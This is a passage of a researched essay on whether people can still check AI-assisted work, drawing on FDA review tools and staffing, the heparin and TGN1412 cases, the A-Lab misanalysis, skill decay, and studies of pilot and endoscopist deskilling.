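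Biology gives good reasons to think he could be right about safety. An antibody that fits a human protein closely may not fit the monkey version, so it may do nothing in a monkey and still be dangerous in a person. In the TGN1412 trial of 2006, six volunteers became critically ill from an antibody that monkeys had tolerated. Animal tests can also make a safe drug look harmful. A monkey's immune system may attack a human antibody because it is human, and the monkey may then fall ill or clear the drug so quickly that researchers learn little from the rest of the study. A company that trusts such a result may abandon a medicine that would have helped people. Tests on human tissue avoid the difference between species, and data from patients abroad is more relevant than either animal or tissue tests.

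Replacing a poor test with a better one makes drugs safer if the new test finds errors the designers have not already looked for. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate drugs are dangerous. An animal test that catches half of them would stop 25, while an AI model that catches 70% would stop 35. But if the designers have already screened the candidates with that model, the 15 dangerous drugs left are the ones it misses, so running it again as a safety test would catch none of them. The animal test would catch seven or eight if its mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

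The FDA's plan reduces this danger by combining AI with human tissue and patient data, which do not depend on the model's assumptions. The danger would grow if regulators accepted a model's prediction without other evidence, or if companies and regulators relied on the same few models. Someone also has to find out how often a model is right, and for an entirely new kind of antibody there may be few past cases to test the model against.

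So far the change is narrower than the announcement might suggest. The FDA's December 2025 draft guidance identifies types of monoclonal antibody for which companies could shorten or skip six-month studies in monkeys and other primates, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance to Reduce Non-Human Primate Testing for Monoclonal Antibodies*. When companies do test on animals, the agency still expects them to use a species in which the antibody binds its target and has the intended effect, according to BioSpace's *FDA Moves to Cut Back on Testing Antibodies on Primates*.

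### AI tools for reviewers

A company seeking approval for a drug sends the FDA its laboratory results, trial data and manufacturing records. Reviewers look for weaknesses in this evidence and judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. In June 2025, the agency gave its staff Elsa, a language model that helps them read, write and summarise documents. At the launch, the FDA said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial plans and to identify which sites to inspect first. Elsa can also summarise reports of side effects.

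In December 2025, the FDA introduced AI agents for more complex work, including reviews of new products and "review validation", so AI may help check reviews as well as write them. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the agency launched Elsa 4.0 together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and data. Reviewers previously had to upload the documents they wanted Elsa to read. Now Elsa can search the agency's data for them, so it also influences which evidence they see.

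By December 2025, more than 70% of FDA staff were voluntarily using Elsa, the agency's AI tool. In April 2026, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that more than 90% of the agency's reviewers used AI tools to speed up drug approvals, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Neither figure measures how much of a typical review AI does, because someone who uses Elsa only to edit an email also counts as a user.

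These tools could improve reviews. An application can run to many thousands of pages, and a tired reviewer may overlook a table that a search would find. With the agency's data in one place, a reviewer can more easily notice that several related drugs have caused the same side effect. Makary argued that removing tedious work leaves scientists more time for science, and reviewers who use that time to question the evidence may catch more errors.

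The FDA says that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and outputs. This is realistic for some tasks, since checking a chart against its data takes less time than drawing it. A summary of 2,000 side-effect reports is harder to verify. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the cases it mentions are real, but would have to read all the reports to find out whether it left out an important one, and Elsa was supposed to save them that work. Checking a sample of summaries against the full reports would at least give the agency an error rate.

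RAPS's *DIA* reports that FDA officials have seen a growing number of company submissions that use AI. If a company and a reviewer rely on language models with similar weaknesses, both models may miss the same problem.

### Staff losses at the FDA

During 2025, while the agency was expanding its use of AI, it lost about a fifth of the staff in the two centres that review most medicines and vaccines. The FDA's *Net Hiring Data (FY 2023-2027)* gives these headcounts:

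| Centre | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6,058 | 4,888 | −19% |
| Biologics, including vaccines | 1,420 | 1,122 | −21% |

Both centres ended 2025 with fewer people than they had in October 2022. The drug centre lost 746 people between July and September 2025 and hired six.

The headcounts include administrators as well as scientists. In spring 2025, before the largest losses, Makary told senators that the cuts had mainly affected administrative staff and spared reviewers and inspectors, according to RAPS's *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget*. But in January 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025* (Gingery, 2026) reported that the agency had, by its own figure, lost a fifth of its review staff the previous year.

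The government announced about 3,500 layoffs at the FDA before Elsa's launch, as part of wider cuts to the health department, and other staff took early retirement. The timing does not show that AI caused the departures or that the FDA adopted AI to replace the people who left. The agency could have introduced the same tools without losing anyone. Whatever the cause, fewer experienced people are now available to check a growing amount of AI-assisted work.

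Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, described the agency in November as still short of staff. Makary left as commissioner in May, and Gardner (2026), in *The week in charts*, reported on 4 December that the FDA still had no permanent replacement. Its chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had also left, and in July Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quoted a specialist who found it unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI and permanent directors for its drug and biologics centres, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

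Drug reviews have mostly stayed on schedule. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* concludes that the system held together that year, but with far less margin for error. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, agrees that the agency is mostly meeting its targets and that its fundamental decision-making is intact. But in *Federal Service*, Califf (2026) also describes gaps where experienced experts used to advise companies during drug development, and says that the teams that handle inspections and monitor products already on sale are depleted.

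The loss of those advisers is hard to see in the agency's review statistics. An experienced reviewer may warn a company early that its trial is too short to detect a certain side effect. If nobody gives that warning, the company can still submit its application and the FDA can still finish the review on time. The shortage of inspectors and monitoring staff then makes the side effect more likely to go unnoticed after approval.

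## What it takes to check the work

Losing experienced advisers matters because checking a drug or a chemical takes more than running tests. People can test the product, for example by measuring how much chlorine a drum of sodium hypochlorite contains. They can also inspect how the manufacturer made it by visiting the plant, reading its records and tracing its raw materials. But somebody has to decide what to test and inspect. A waterworks knows to ask about bromate only because chemists worked out how it gets into sodium hypochlorite.

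These jobs need different amounts of expertise. A technician can run most routine tests from a written procedure, and machines already run many of them. Checklists cover much of an inspector's work, but an inspector needs more experience than a technician because a badly run plant can keep tidy records. No checklist can fully cover the choice of tests, because it would have to include faults that nobody has thought of yet. The person choosing the tests has to know how the product works, how it is made and how it could fail without visible signs.

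### Heparin that passed its tests

The drug heparin prevents blood clots. Doctors give it before some kinds of heart surgery and during kidney dialysis, and manufacturers extract it mostly from pig intestines. It is a mixture of sugar chains that differ in length and chemical detail, so a chemist cannot identify it by comparing it with a single formula. For decades, manufacturers relied mainly on a clotting test and accepted a sample if it slowed clotting as much as a reference sample did.

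*Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) explains that this test assumed any contaminant would make heparin weaker. That holds only for fillers that don't slow clotting themselves. A batch that was one-fifth chalk, for example, would be about a fifth weaker and would fail. Someone in the supply chain instead added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), which does slow clotting and which chemists can make by altering a cheap arthritis supplement. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) confirms that the adulterant could pass the official US tests of the time, including the one for clotting.

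The first sign of trouble was a series of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. The FDA learned of them on 4 January 2008, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress. Investigators first suspected a medical device, but within days the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, suspected heparin sold by Baxter. CDC researchers later compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not, and the results supported the link to Baxter's heparin.

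The comparison required no understanding of heparin's chemistry, but it could not show what was wrong with the drug or which batches were safe. The FDA could not simply withdraw all heparin, because hundreds of thousands of patients depended on it. Its own scientists had a rough screening method by the end of February, but it probably rejected some good batches too. Officials told GAO that the agency lacked the instruments and expertise to identify the contaminant, so it turned to five outside scientists. A drug company helped one of them by assigning about 30 staff to the problem for up to three months.

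Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues (2008), in *Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate is a major contaminant in Heparin*, examined suspect batches of heparin with several high-resolution techniques. They confirmed that the contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate by making the compound themselves and matching it to the contaminant. The FDA identified the contaminant on 17 March, a little over ten weeks after the first report.

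Two of the outside scientists were paid consultants to firms linked to the contaminated heparin. One had also co-founded the company that lent the 30 staff. That company was waiting for the FDA to rule on its own heparin product. FDA officials said they had no time to deal with these ties and that their staff could judge the scientists' advice independently. When few people understand a subject, a regulator may have to accept help from people with a stake in the outcome. Its own staff then need to understand the chemistry well enough to judge that help.

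Better inspection might have helped, but it probably would not have been enough. The FDA inspected no Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis. It had approved the Changzhou plant that supplied Baxter without visiting it, partly because, as Pew reports, it confused the plant with another in its database. When inspectors went there in February 2008, they found crude heparin from an unacceptable supplier and weak procedures for removing impurities. Baxter had audited the plant five months earlier. Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA inspection program under scrutiny* reports that Baxter claimed to have found similar problems, but a congressman quoted in Vote Smart's *Hearing of the Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee* suggested that the audit had found almost no major ones.

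BioPharm International's *Heparin products target deliberate adulteration says Baxter CEO* reports that Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre, testified that inspecting this plant would not have prevented the problem, because contaminated heparin also came from elsewhere. FDA investigators believe that Chinese producers of crude heparin added OSCS to cut costs, though Chinese officials denied that the contamination happened in China. The raw material came from thousands of small farms and passed through many workshops before reaching a large plant. An inspector at the plant could have watched staff test a contaminated delivery correctly and then accept it.

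Doctors noticed the harm because it was sudden. Of the adverse events reported to the FDA for heparin drugs, 176 took place in February 2008, compared with 13 in February 2007. Even so, tests on stored samples later showed that contaminated heparin had entered the supply by May 2006, about 20 months before the alarm. At least ten countries found OSCS in their heparin, but only the United States and Germany saw a rise in reactions. In the other countries, only a chemical test could find it. If OSCS had slowly damaged the kidneys of people already on dialysis, the harm might have gone unnoticed everywhere.

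The death toll remains uncertain. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives the often-cited figures of 81 deaths and 785 serious reactions, while Devlin and colleagues put the deaths in North America alone at more than 100. According to GAO, the FDA reviewed 94 reported deaths and could not establish that contaminated heparin had caused any of them. Many of the patients were already very ill, and only 13 of the reports gave the batch number.

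The new official tests are good evidence that expertise can outlast the experts who supplied it. One uses nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how a molecule's atoms are arranged by measuring how they respond to radio waves in a strong magnetic field. Szajek and colleagues describe how a panel of experts designed a simpler version for technicians in heparin plants, because only highly trained specialists can interpret heparin's full pattern of signals. The technician looks for five groups of signals that heparin should produce and checks that certain other regions contain no signals. The experts tried the method on 31 samples before relying on it.

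Technicians can keep using this test without knowing how its designers chose the signals. But it detects only contaminants that produce a signal in the wrong place, and Devlin and colleagues warn that screening methods aimed mainly at OSCS may protect poorly against a different substance, so someone who understands heparin will have to notice when the tests need to change.

A good test also achieves nothing if nobody runs it. *Tiny lives, big failures* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the World Health Organization issued an alert about contaminated syrups that had killed 20 children in India. The contaminants were diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. Similar poisonings go back to 1937, and chemists had known for decades what to look for. Preventing such deaths requires stricter enforcement, and they could happen even in a country that kept all its experts.

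### An antibody that behaved differently in people

The antibody tested in the TGN1412 trial of 2006 was exactly what its makers intended. It attached to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells. A T cell normally needs a signal from its own target and another through CD28 to become fully active, but TGN1412 could activate T cells with almost no signal from their targets. In animals, it had mainly multiplied the T cells that restrain immune responses, so its developers hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

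Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the doctors who took over the volunteers' care, describe the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412*. In London, six healthy young men received the drug and two received a placebo. Staff started the infusions ten minutes apart. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after a dose, so most of the men had had their infusions before anyone fell ill. The six men's immune systems released a flood of *cytokines*, the molecules that cells use to trigger inflammation. Within 16 hours, all six were critically ill, with lung injury and failing kidneys. They all survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

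*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* recounts that, despite speculation about contamination, the British regulator found the drug pure and correctly formulated. More product testing or a stricter factory inspection would therefore have found nothing. The developers had relied on tests that could not detect this danger.

Scientists then suspected that CD28 was slightly different in monkeys, so the antibody bound to it less well. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports a study of 25 monkeys that ruled this out. The part of CD28 outside the cell was identical to the human version, and TGN1412 bound to monkey and human T cells about equally well. Binding is an obvious check when choosing an animal for a safety test, and here it would have given false reassurance.

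TGN1412 made the volunteers ill by activating *effector memory T cells*, which remain in the body after an infection and respond quickly if it returns. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains that these cells keep CD28 in humans but lose it in macaques, the monkeys used in the tests. Without CD28, the macaques' cells did not respond to TGN1412. Laboratory mice do not develop effector memory T cells because they live in such clean conditions.

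Tests on human cells could have exposed the problem, but only if they were set up correctly. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes new laboratory procedures in which researchers fixed the antibody to a surface before exposing human white blood cells to it. The cells then released large amounts of cytokines. According to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*, the reaction appeared only when the antibody was fixed to a surface, which imitates conditions inside organs. A technician can now repeat the experiment from the published method, but devising it took people who understood how T cells meet an antibody in the body.

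It took years to find the cause. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412* dates a probable explanation to 2010, and *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that the science took six years to work out. *Living in LALA land?* adds that scientists seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which attaches to different cells.

This case also shows the limits of expertise. The specialists who designed and approved the trial worked without AI and still missed the danger. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, argues that a small release of cytokines in monkeys should have made them more careful. That is easier to see in hindsight, but only a specialist could have used that kind of clue.

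One of the simplest remedies, waiting a day after giving the drug to the first man, requires no knowledge of T cells. It would have left one person critically ill instead of six. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reports that an official panel made 22 recommendations for first trials in people. Regulators will also still need experts to consult. Neil Williams, an immunologist at the University of Bristol, told Chemistry World, in *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials*, that avoiding a repeat would also depend on regulators seeking the right expert opinion.

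### A robot laboratory's new materials

In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, including Nathan Szymanski and Gerbrand Ceder, described an autonomous laboratory, the A-Lab, in *Nature*. It used AI to check the work as well as do it. The team gave it 58 target compounds that computer calculations had predicted would be stable. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine-learning models judged from X-ray measurements whether each attempt had worked. If an attempt had failed, the software tried another recipe. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the targets, all new compounds.

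The X-ray method works because atoms in a crystal form regular layers. X-rays scatter strongly from a set of layers only at angles that satisfy this equation:

*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the X-rays, *d* is the distance between layers and *θ* is the angle at which the X-rays strike them. Angles that give strong reflections appear as peaks on a chart. Chemists compare the positions and heights of these peaks with those a proposed structure would produce.

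Two different materials can have nearly the same main diffraction peaks. In a crystal that contains two metals, for example, the metals may alternate in a strict order or be scattered at random over the same positions, and the distances between layers can be almost identical in both cases. But the ordered version repeats over a longer distance, which produces a few extra peaks that may be faint. A chemist who wants to claim that the crystal is ordered has to look for those peaks.

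Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the results within days. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and several colleagues then reanalysed the A-Lab's data and concluded in a 2024 paper that the lab had not discovered any new materials. Some of the matches between predicted and measured peaks were poor, and in many cases the sample was more likely to be a known disordered material. Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the A-Lab had, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

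The A-Lab tested every sample, but its tests were unlikely to expose a mistake in the calculations that supplied its targets. Those calculations were based on the assumption that the atoms were in strict order, and the A-Lab then analyzed its samples by looking for the same ordered structures. The critics found the mistake because they knew that real crystals of this kind are often disordered.

The A-Lab case is relevant because the mistake was corrected using data the team had published, by specialists who were willing to spend weeks on someone else's results. A company that keeps its data secret, in a field with few specialists left, could repeat such a mistake for much longer. The mislabelled powder put nobody at risk, and the A-Lab's models are now several years old, so a current AI system might consider disorder without being prompted.

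### What a trial with no injuries can rule out

Clinical trials can expose a danger that nobody predicted, but even a large one leaves room for rare injuries.

Suppose a drug causes a certain injury in a proportion *p* of the people who take it. The chance that none of *n* people will be injured is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no injuries, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

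(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the injury rate. This is called the *rule of three*. If 30,000 people take a vaccine and none has a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. Among a billion recipients, that would be 100,000 cases.

The true rate could be well below the upper bound, or even zero. But a trial can also rule out less than its size suggests. If half of the 30,000 volunteers received a placebo, only the other 15,000 count, and the bound rises to 1 in 5,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million treated people. For very small trials, researchers have to solve the equation exactly. Even if all six men who received TGN1412 had stayed well, the result would have been consistent with a drug that makes 39% of people critically ill.

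The rule applies only to injuries that investigators would recognise and that would appear before the trial ends. An injury that takes five years to develop will produce no cases in a one-year trial, however many people take part.

A drug's harm is also harder to detect when it resembles something common. Suppose 1% of people in a certain age group have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises this to 1.1%. A one-year trial with 15,000 people in each group would see about 150 heart attacks with the placebo and 165 with the drug. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of 18, so investigators would probably not notice the extra 15. If a billion people took the drug, it would cause a million extra heart attacks a year.

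Monitoring after approval can detect some of these harms because far more people are then taking the drug. The heparin reports show that this can work well for a sudden reaction, but that investigators can conclude little when doctors do not record which batch a patient received.

### Metformin and the case for trusting trials

Doctors often prescribe drugs without a full explanation of how they work. *The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years. Scientists still do not fully understand its mechanism. If trials and long experience are a good enough reason to trust metformin, regulators could accept an AI-designed drug on the same grounds, even if nobody could explain its design.

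This objection is sound for many drugs. A well-run trial can reveal a large benefit or a common side effect whether the drug came from a plant, a chemist or a computer. Even the TGN1412 disaster partly supports it, since the trial exposed the danger before the drug reached any patients.

But a trial provides evidence only about the product that the volunteers took, so later batches have to match it. Doctors had used heparin since 1935, but its long safety record did not protect patients from OSCS. Manufacturers can fairly easily confirm that a batch of metformin is the right substance, because metformin is a single small molecule. This is much harder for heparin, an antibody or a living vaccine, where small differences may matter and nobody can measure them all.

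People also knew more about metformin than the objection suggests. Carter points out that it emerged from a long series of experiments by people, including herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. Doctors also knew to watch for a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, because phenformin, a closely related drug, had caused it and been withdrawn in many countries in the 1970s. An AI might propose a molecule with no closely related drugs, and then nobody could use a similar drug's history to help decide what to measure.

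Chemical plants are a harder case for the objection, because nobody can build 30,000 copies of a reactor and count how many explode. The rule of three applies to years of operation as well as to people. A plant that has run for ten years without a major accident could still have an accident rate of 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. Even a thousand similar plants with the same clean record would leave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 per plant per year, and a new process has no record. Engineers therefore have to judge its safety largely by understanding it, for example by calculating how fast the reaction will heat up if the cooling fails.

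### When a flaw is harder to find than to produce

Carter, a computational biologist, uses metformin to introduce a broader worry that AI systems may produce scientific knowledge in concepts people do not share, or in forms better suited to other AI systems. He calls this the "legibility problem". It concerns whether people can understand the results, rather than what happens inside a neural network.

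He compares science with chess, where people trust the best programs because they win, even though they play moves that grandmasters cannot fully explain. That trust would be harder to justify in medicine. A chess game ends within hours, under fixed rules, and anyone can see who won. The harm from a vaccine or a new chemical process may take years to appear, and people first have to decide which outcomes would count as failure.

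Carter mainly fears that useful discoveries will go unused because people cannot apply what they cannot interpret. His own example suggests otherwise, since doctors prescribe metformin without fully understanding it. If an AI-designed drug did well in trials, companies would have good reason to sell it, and people might never learn how it works. The danger would then be that society uses such discoveries without being able to tell when one is wrong.

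Rather than slow research down, he proposes new places to store and question AI-generated findings, AI systems that specialise in explaining them, and research into how communities of AI scientists develop their ideas. Good explanations would help an expert who is looking for a mistake, but they would be less useful to someone without the training to recognise a false one, because a fluent explanation of a wrong result can be just as convincing as one of a correct result.

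In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Thomas Koberda (2026) writes that someone with little expertise may be able to get a sophisticated mathematical argument from an AI, but finding a subtle flaw in it can take years of training. He reasons from mathematical practice and does not measure this difference in expertise. Mathematicians have a partial remedy in proof-checking software, which can establish whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. As Koberda notes, this does not explain what the result means or why the argument works.

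The closest thing to a proof checker in immunology and industrial chemistry is a laboratory test, which also checks only what someone chose to check. The clotting test correctly showed that a sample slowed clotting, but people wrongly concluded that the sample was pure heparin.

Judging work can be easier than producing it. For example, designing a nanobody that binds its target is difficult, but testing whether it binds is routine. But AI is likely to be especially good at producing designs that pass known tests, because developers can train it on the test results. A larger share of the remaining flaws would then be ones that no existing test can detect.

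Koberda also argues that a strong doctoral thesis used to be good evidence that its author was a capable mathematician, and that AI has weakened that inference. Something similar may happen with safety studies for chemical plants. A thorough study used to suggest that the company employed engineers who understood the process and could help if something unexpected happened. An AI might now write an equally thorough one for a company that has no such engineers, and a regulator could not tell the difference by reading it.

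## How people lose skills they no longer practise

People who stop doing a task gradually get worse at it, so a company can keep all its engineers and still lose the ability to check an AI's work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation makes this likely. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators were beginning to supervise equipment they had once controlled by hand.

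### Hard cases without practice

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, which may happen only rarely. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both watching and taking over harder.

Taking over control of a process requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, and the process swings above and below the target. The sense of when and how much to adjust fades without use, so someone who has monitored a plant for years may control it like a beginner. If the readings then look strange, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill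 than on an ordinary day.

Operators also need to understand the process. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge most easily when they use it often, and that they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Someone who has studied the plant only in a classroom will probably not understand or remember much. Operators who controlled a plant by hand kept track of its current state, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a sense of how it was running. A person who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

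Even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a tank develops a slowly growing leak, its controller will keep opening the inlet valve further, and the level will look normal until the valve is fully open.

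Companies often install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than people do. The operator therefore cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether it seems acceptable. Bainbridge, writing about computers that followed explicit rules, called this "an impossible task". A learned controller like the one at Yokkaichi is even harder to check.

In 1983, automated plants still had operators who had learned their jobs through manual control. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Her paper is mostly reasoning and contains few measurements. But she noted that a skilled takeover is unnecessary if a process can be shut down automatically, simply and cheaply. Many chemical plants have equipment that does this, so the loss of manual skill matters most where stopping the process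 is itself dangerous or expensive. For such processes she recommended regular manual control or simulator practice, and she observed that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least experience of problems.

### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined results from 53 articles about people who learned a skill and then stopped using it. They measured the loss as follows:

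*d* = (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *S*

Here *M*₁ is a group's average score just after training, *M*₂ is its average after the break, and *S* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Across 178 results covering 8,719 people, the average *d* was −0.95. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person after the break would outscore only about 17% of freshly trained people.

Longer breaks generally led to larger losses, but the pattern was uneven. The average *d* was −1.01 after breaks of one to seven days, −0.65 after one to three months and −1.27 after more than a year. The smaller loss after one to three months does not show that skills recovered, because the studies of different intervals used different tasks and people. The figure for more than a year comes from only three results. The review therefore provides good evidence that unused skills fade, but little evidence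 of how fast.

A newer review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), gives a better estimate of how quickly people lose skills because it combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers skills that involve physical movement. Without practice, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

The type of skill also matters. Arthur and colleagues found a larger average loss for mental tasks (−1.15) than for physical ones (−0.75), and a much larger loss in accuracy (−1.00) than in speed (−0.32). Checking AI's work is mostly mental and depends on accuracy, so these results suggest that the ability to do it is prone to larger losses.

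These averages probably exaggerate how much skill an expert who supervises AI would lose. About 88% of the results in the 1998 review came from laboratories, where people typically learned a task to a set standard and then stopped doing it. A chemist with 20 years' experience has practised far beyond that standard, and earlier research suggests that this extra practice slows forgetting. A chemist who reviews an AI's work also still thinks about chemistry every day. Experts may also recover quickly once they start practising again. According to the 2025 review, researchers should separate what people have retained from what they relearn during testing.

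Some older evidence comes from the chemical industry itself. Rigg, Gray and colleagues wrote in 1982 that researchers had observed this kind of decline in chemical operators, astronauts and army riflemen, and that for many tasks it was significant within a few weeks. This evidence long predates AI and concerns procedures that people had stopped practising for any reason.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

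Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, and they still think about flying while it does much of the work. In an experiment published in 2014, sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a NASA simulator with different automatic systems switched on and off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience.

The 16 pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. Only two said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer. But when the pilots approached the airport without either aid, none strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, and only one drifted too far to the side.

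The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The experimenters replaced the computer that normally handles navigation with older radio equipment, which all the pilots had trained on but none still practised with. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing if they could not see the runway.

The experimenters also turned off the automatic fault warnings and made one altimeter give false readings. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. An expert checking an AI's work faces a similar problem. A chemist may sense that a result is odd, but also has to remember which other measurement would show whether it is wrong, and then check that measurement.

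The experiment cannot establish that automation caused these errors, because it had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation and no earlier scores for the same pilots. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors, which suggests that those who actively follow what the automation is doing may keep more of their skill. But some pilots may also be less attentive than others, with or without automation.

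In the hardest test, the experimenters made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until they set off a warning that the aircraft was close to a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute of the fault, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the fault began, killing all 228 people on board.

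French investigators found that the co-pilots in this accident had never trained to fly manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. People often cite the accident as proof that automation erodes skill, but the co-pilots may never have had these skills, which would make it closer to never-skilling. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

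Air travel became much safer during the decades when airlines automated their cockpits. Passengers can therefore become safer overall even as pilots lose some skill, because automation prevents more accidents than the lost skill causes. The same could be true of AI in a chemical plant. But a larger share of the remaining accidents will happen when the automation fails and the crew is out of practice.

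### Endoscopists after AI arrived

The most discussed evidence about AI and experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large intestine to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without this help after they had become used to it.

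Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

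The study's main weaknesses are that it was observational and short. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for months, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. The workload did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

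The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for every difference, and they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of the patients.

With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, still lower than the 28.4% before doctors had the AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Since the AI is supposed to raise detection, something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate for everyone. The doctors' attention may also have slipped so much that the AI only partly made up for it.

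*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes another objection: doctors found no fewer advanced adenomas per colonoscopy than before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because advanced adenomas are often large, and doctors who have become less attentive may miss mainly small ones.

Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused and motivated without it. If so, the problem may be a change of habit that doctors could reverse fairly easily, but patients' adenomas would still go unnoticed in the meantime.

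A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, after matching the two groups of patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed kept a high detection rate in the rooms without it, and weaker doctors showed no significant change. This study was also observational and covered a single centre, but three years is long enough for gradual forgetting to appear.

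In both studies, doctors still did about half of their colonoscopies without AI, so the results can't be used to predict what would happen to doctors who always used it. If the longer study is right, regular unaided work may be enough to preserve the skill.

### Learning with a chatbot

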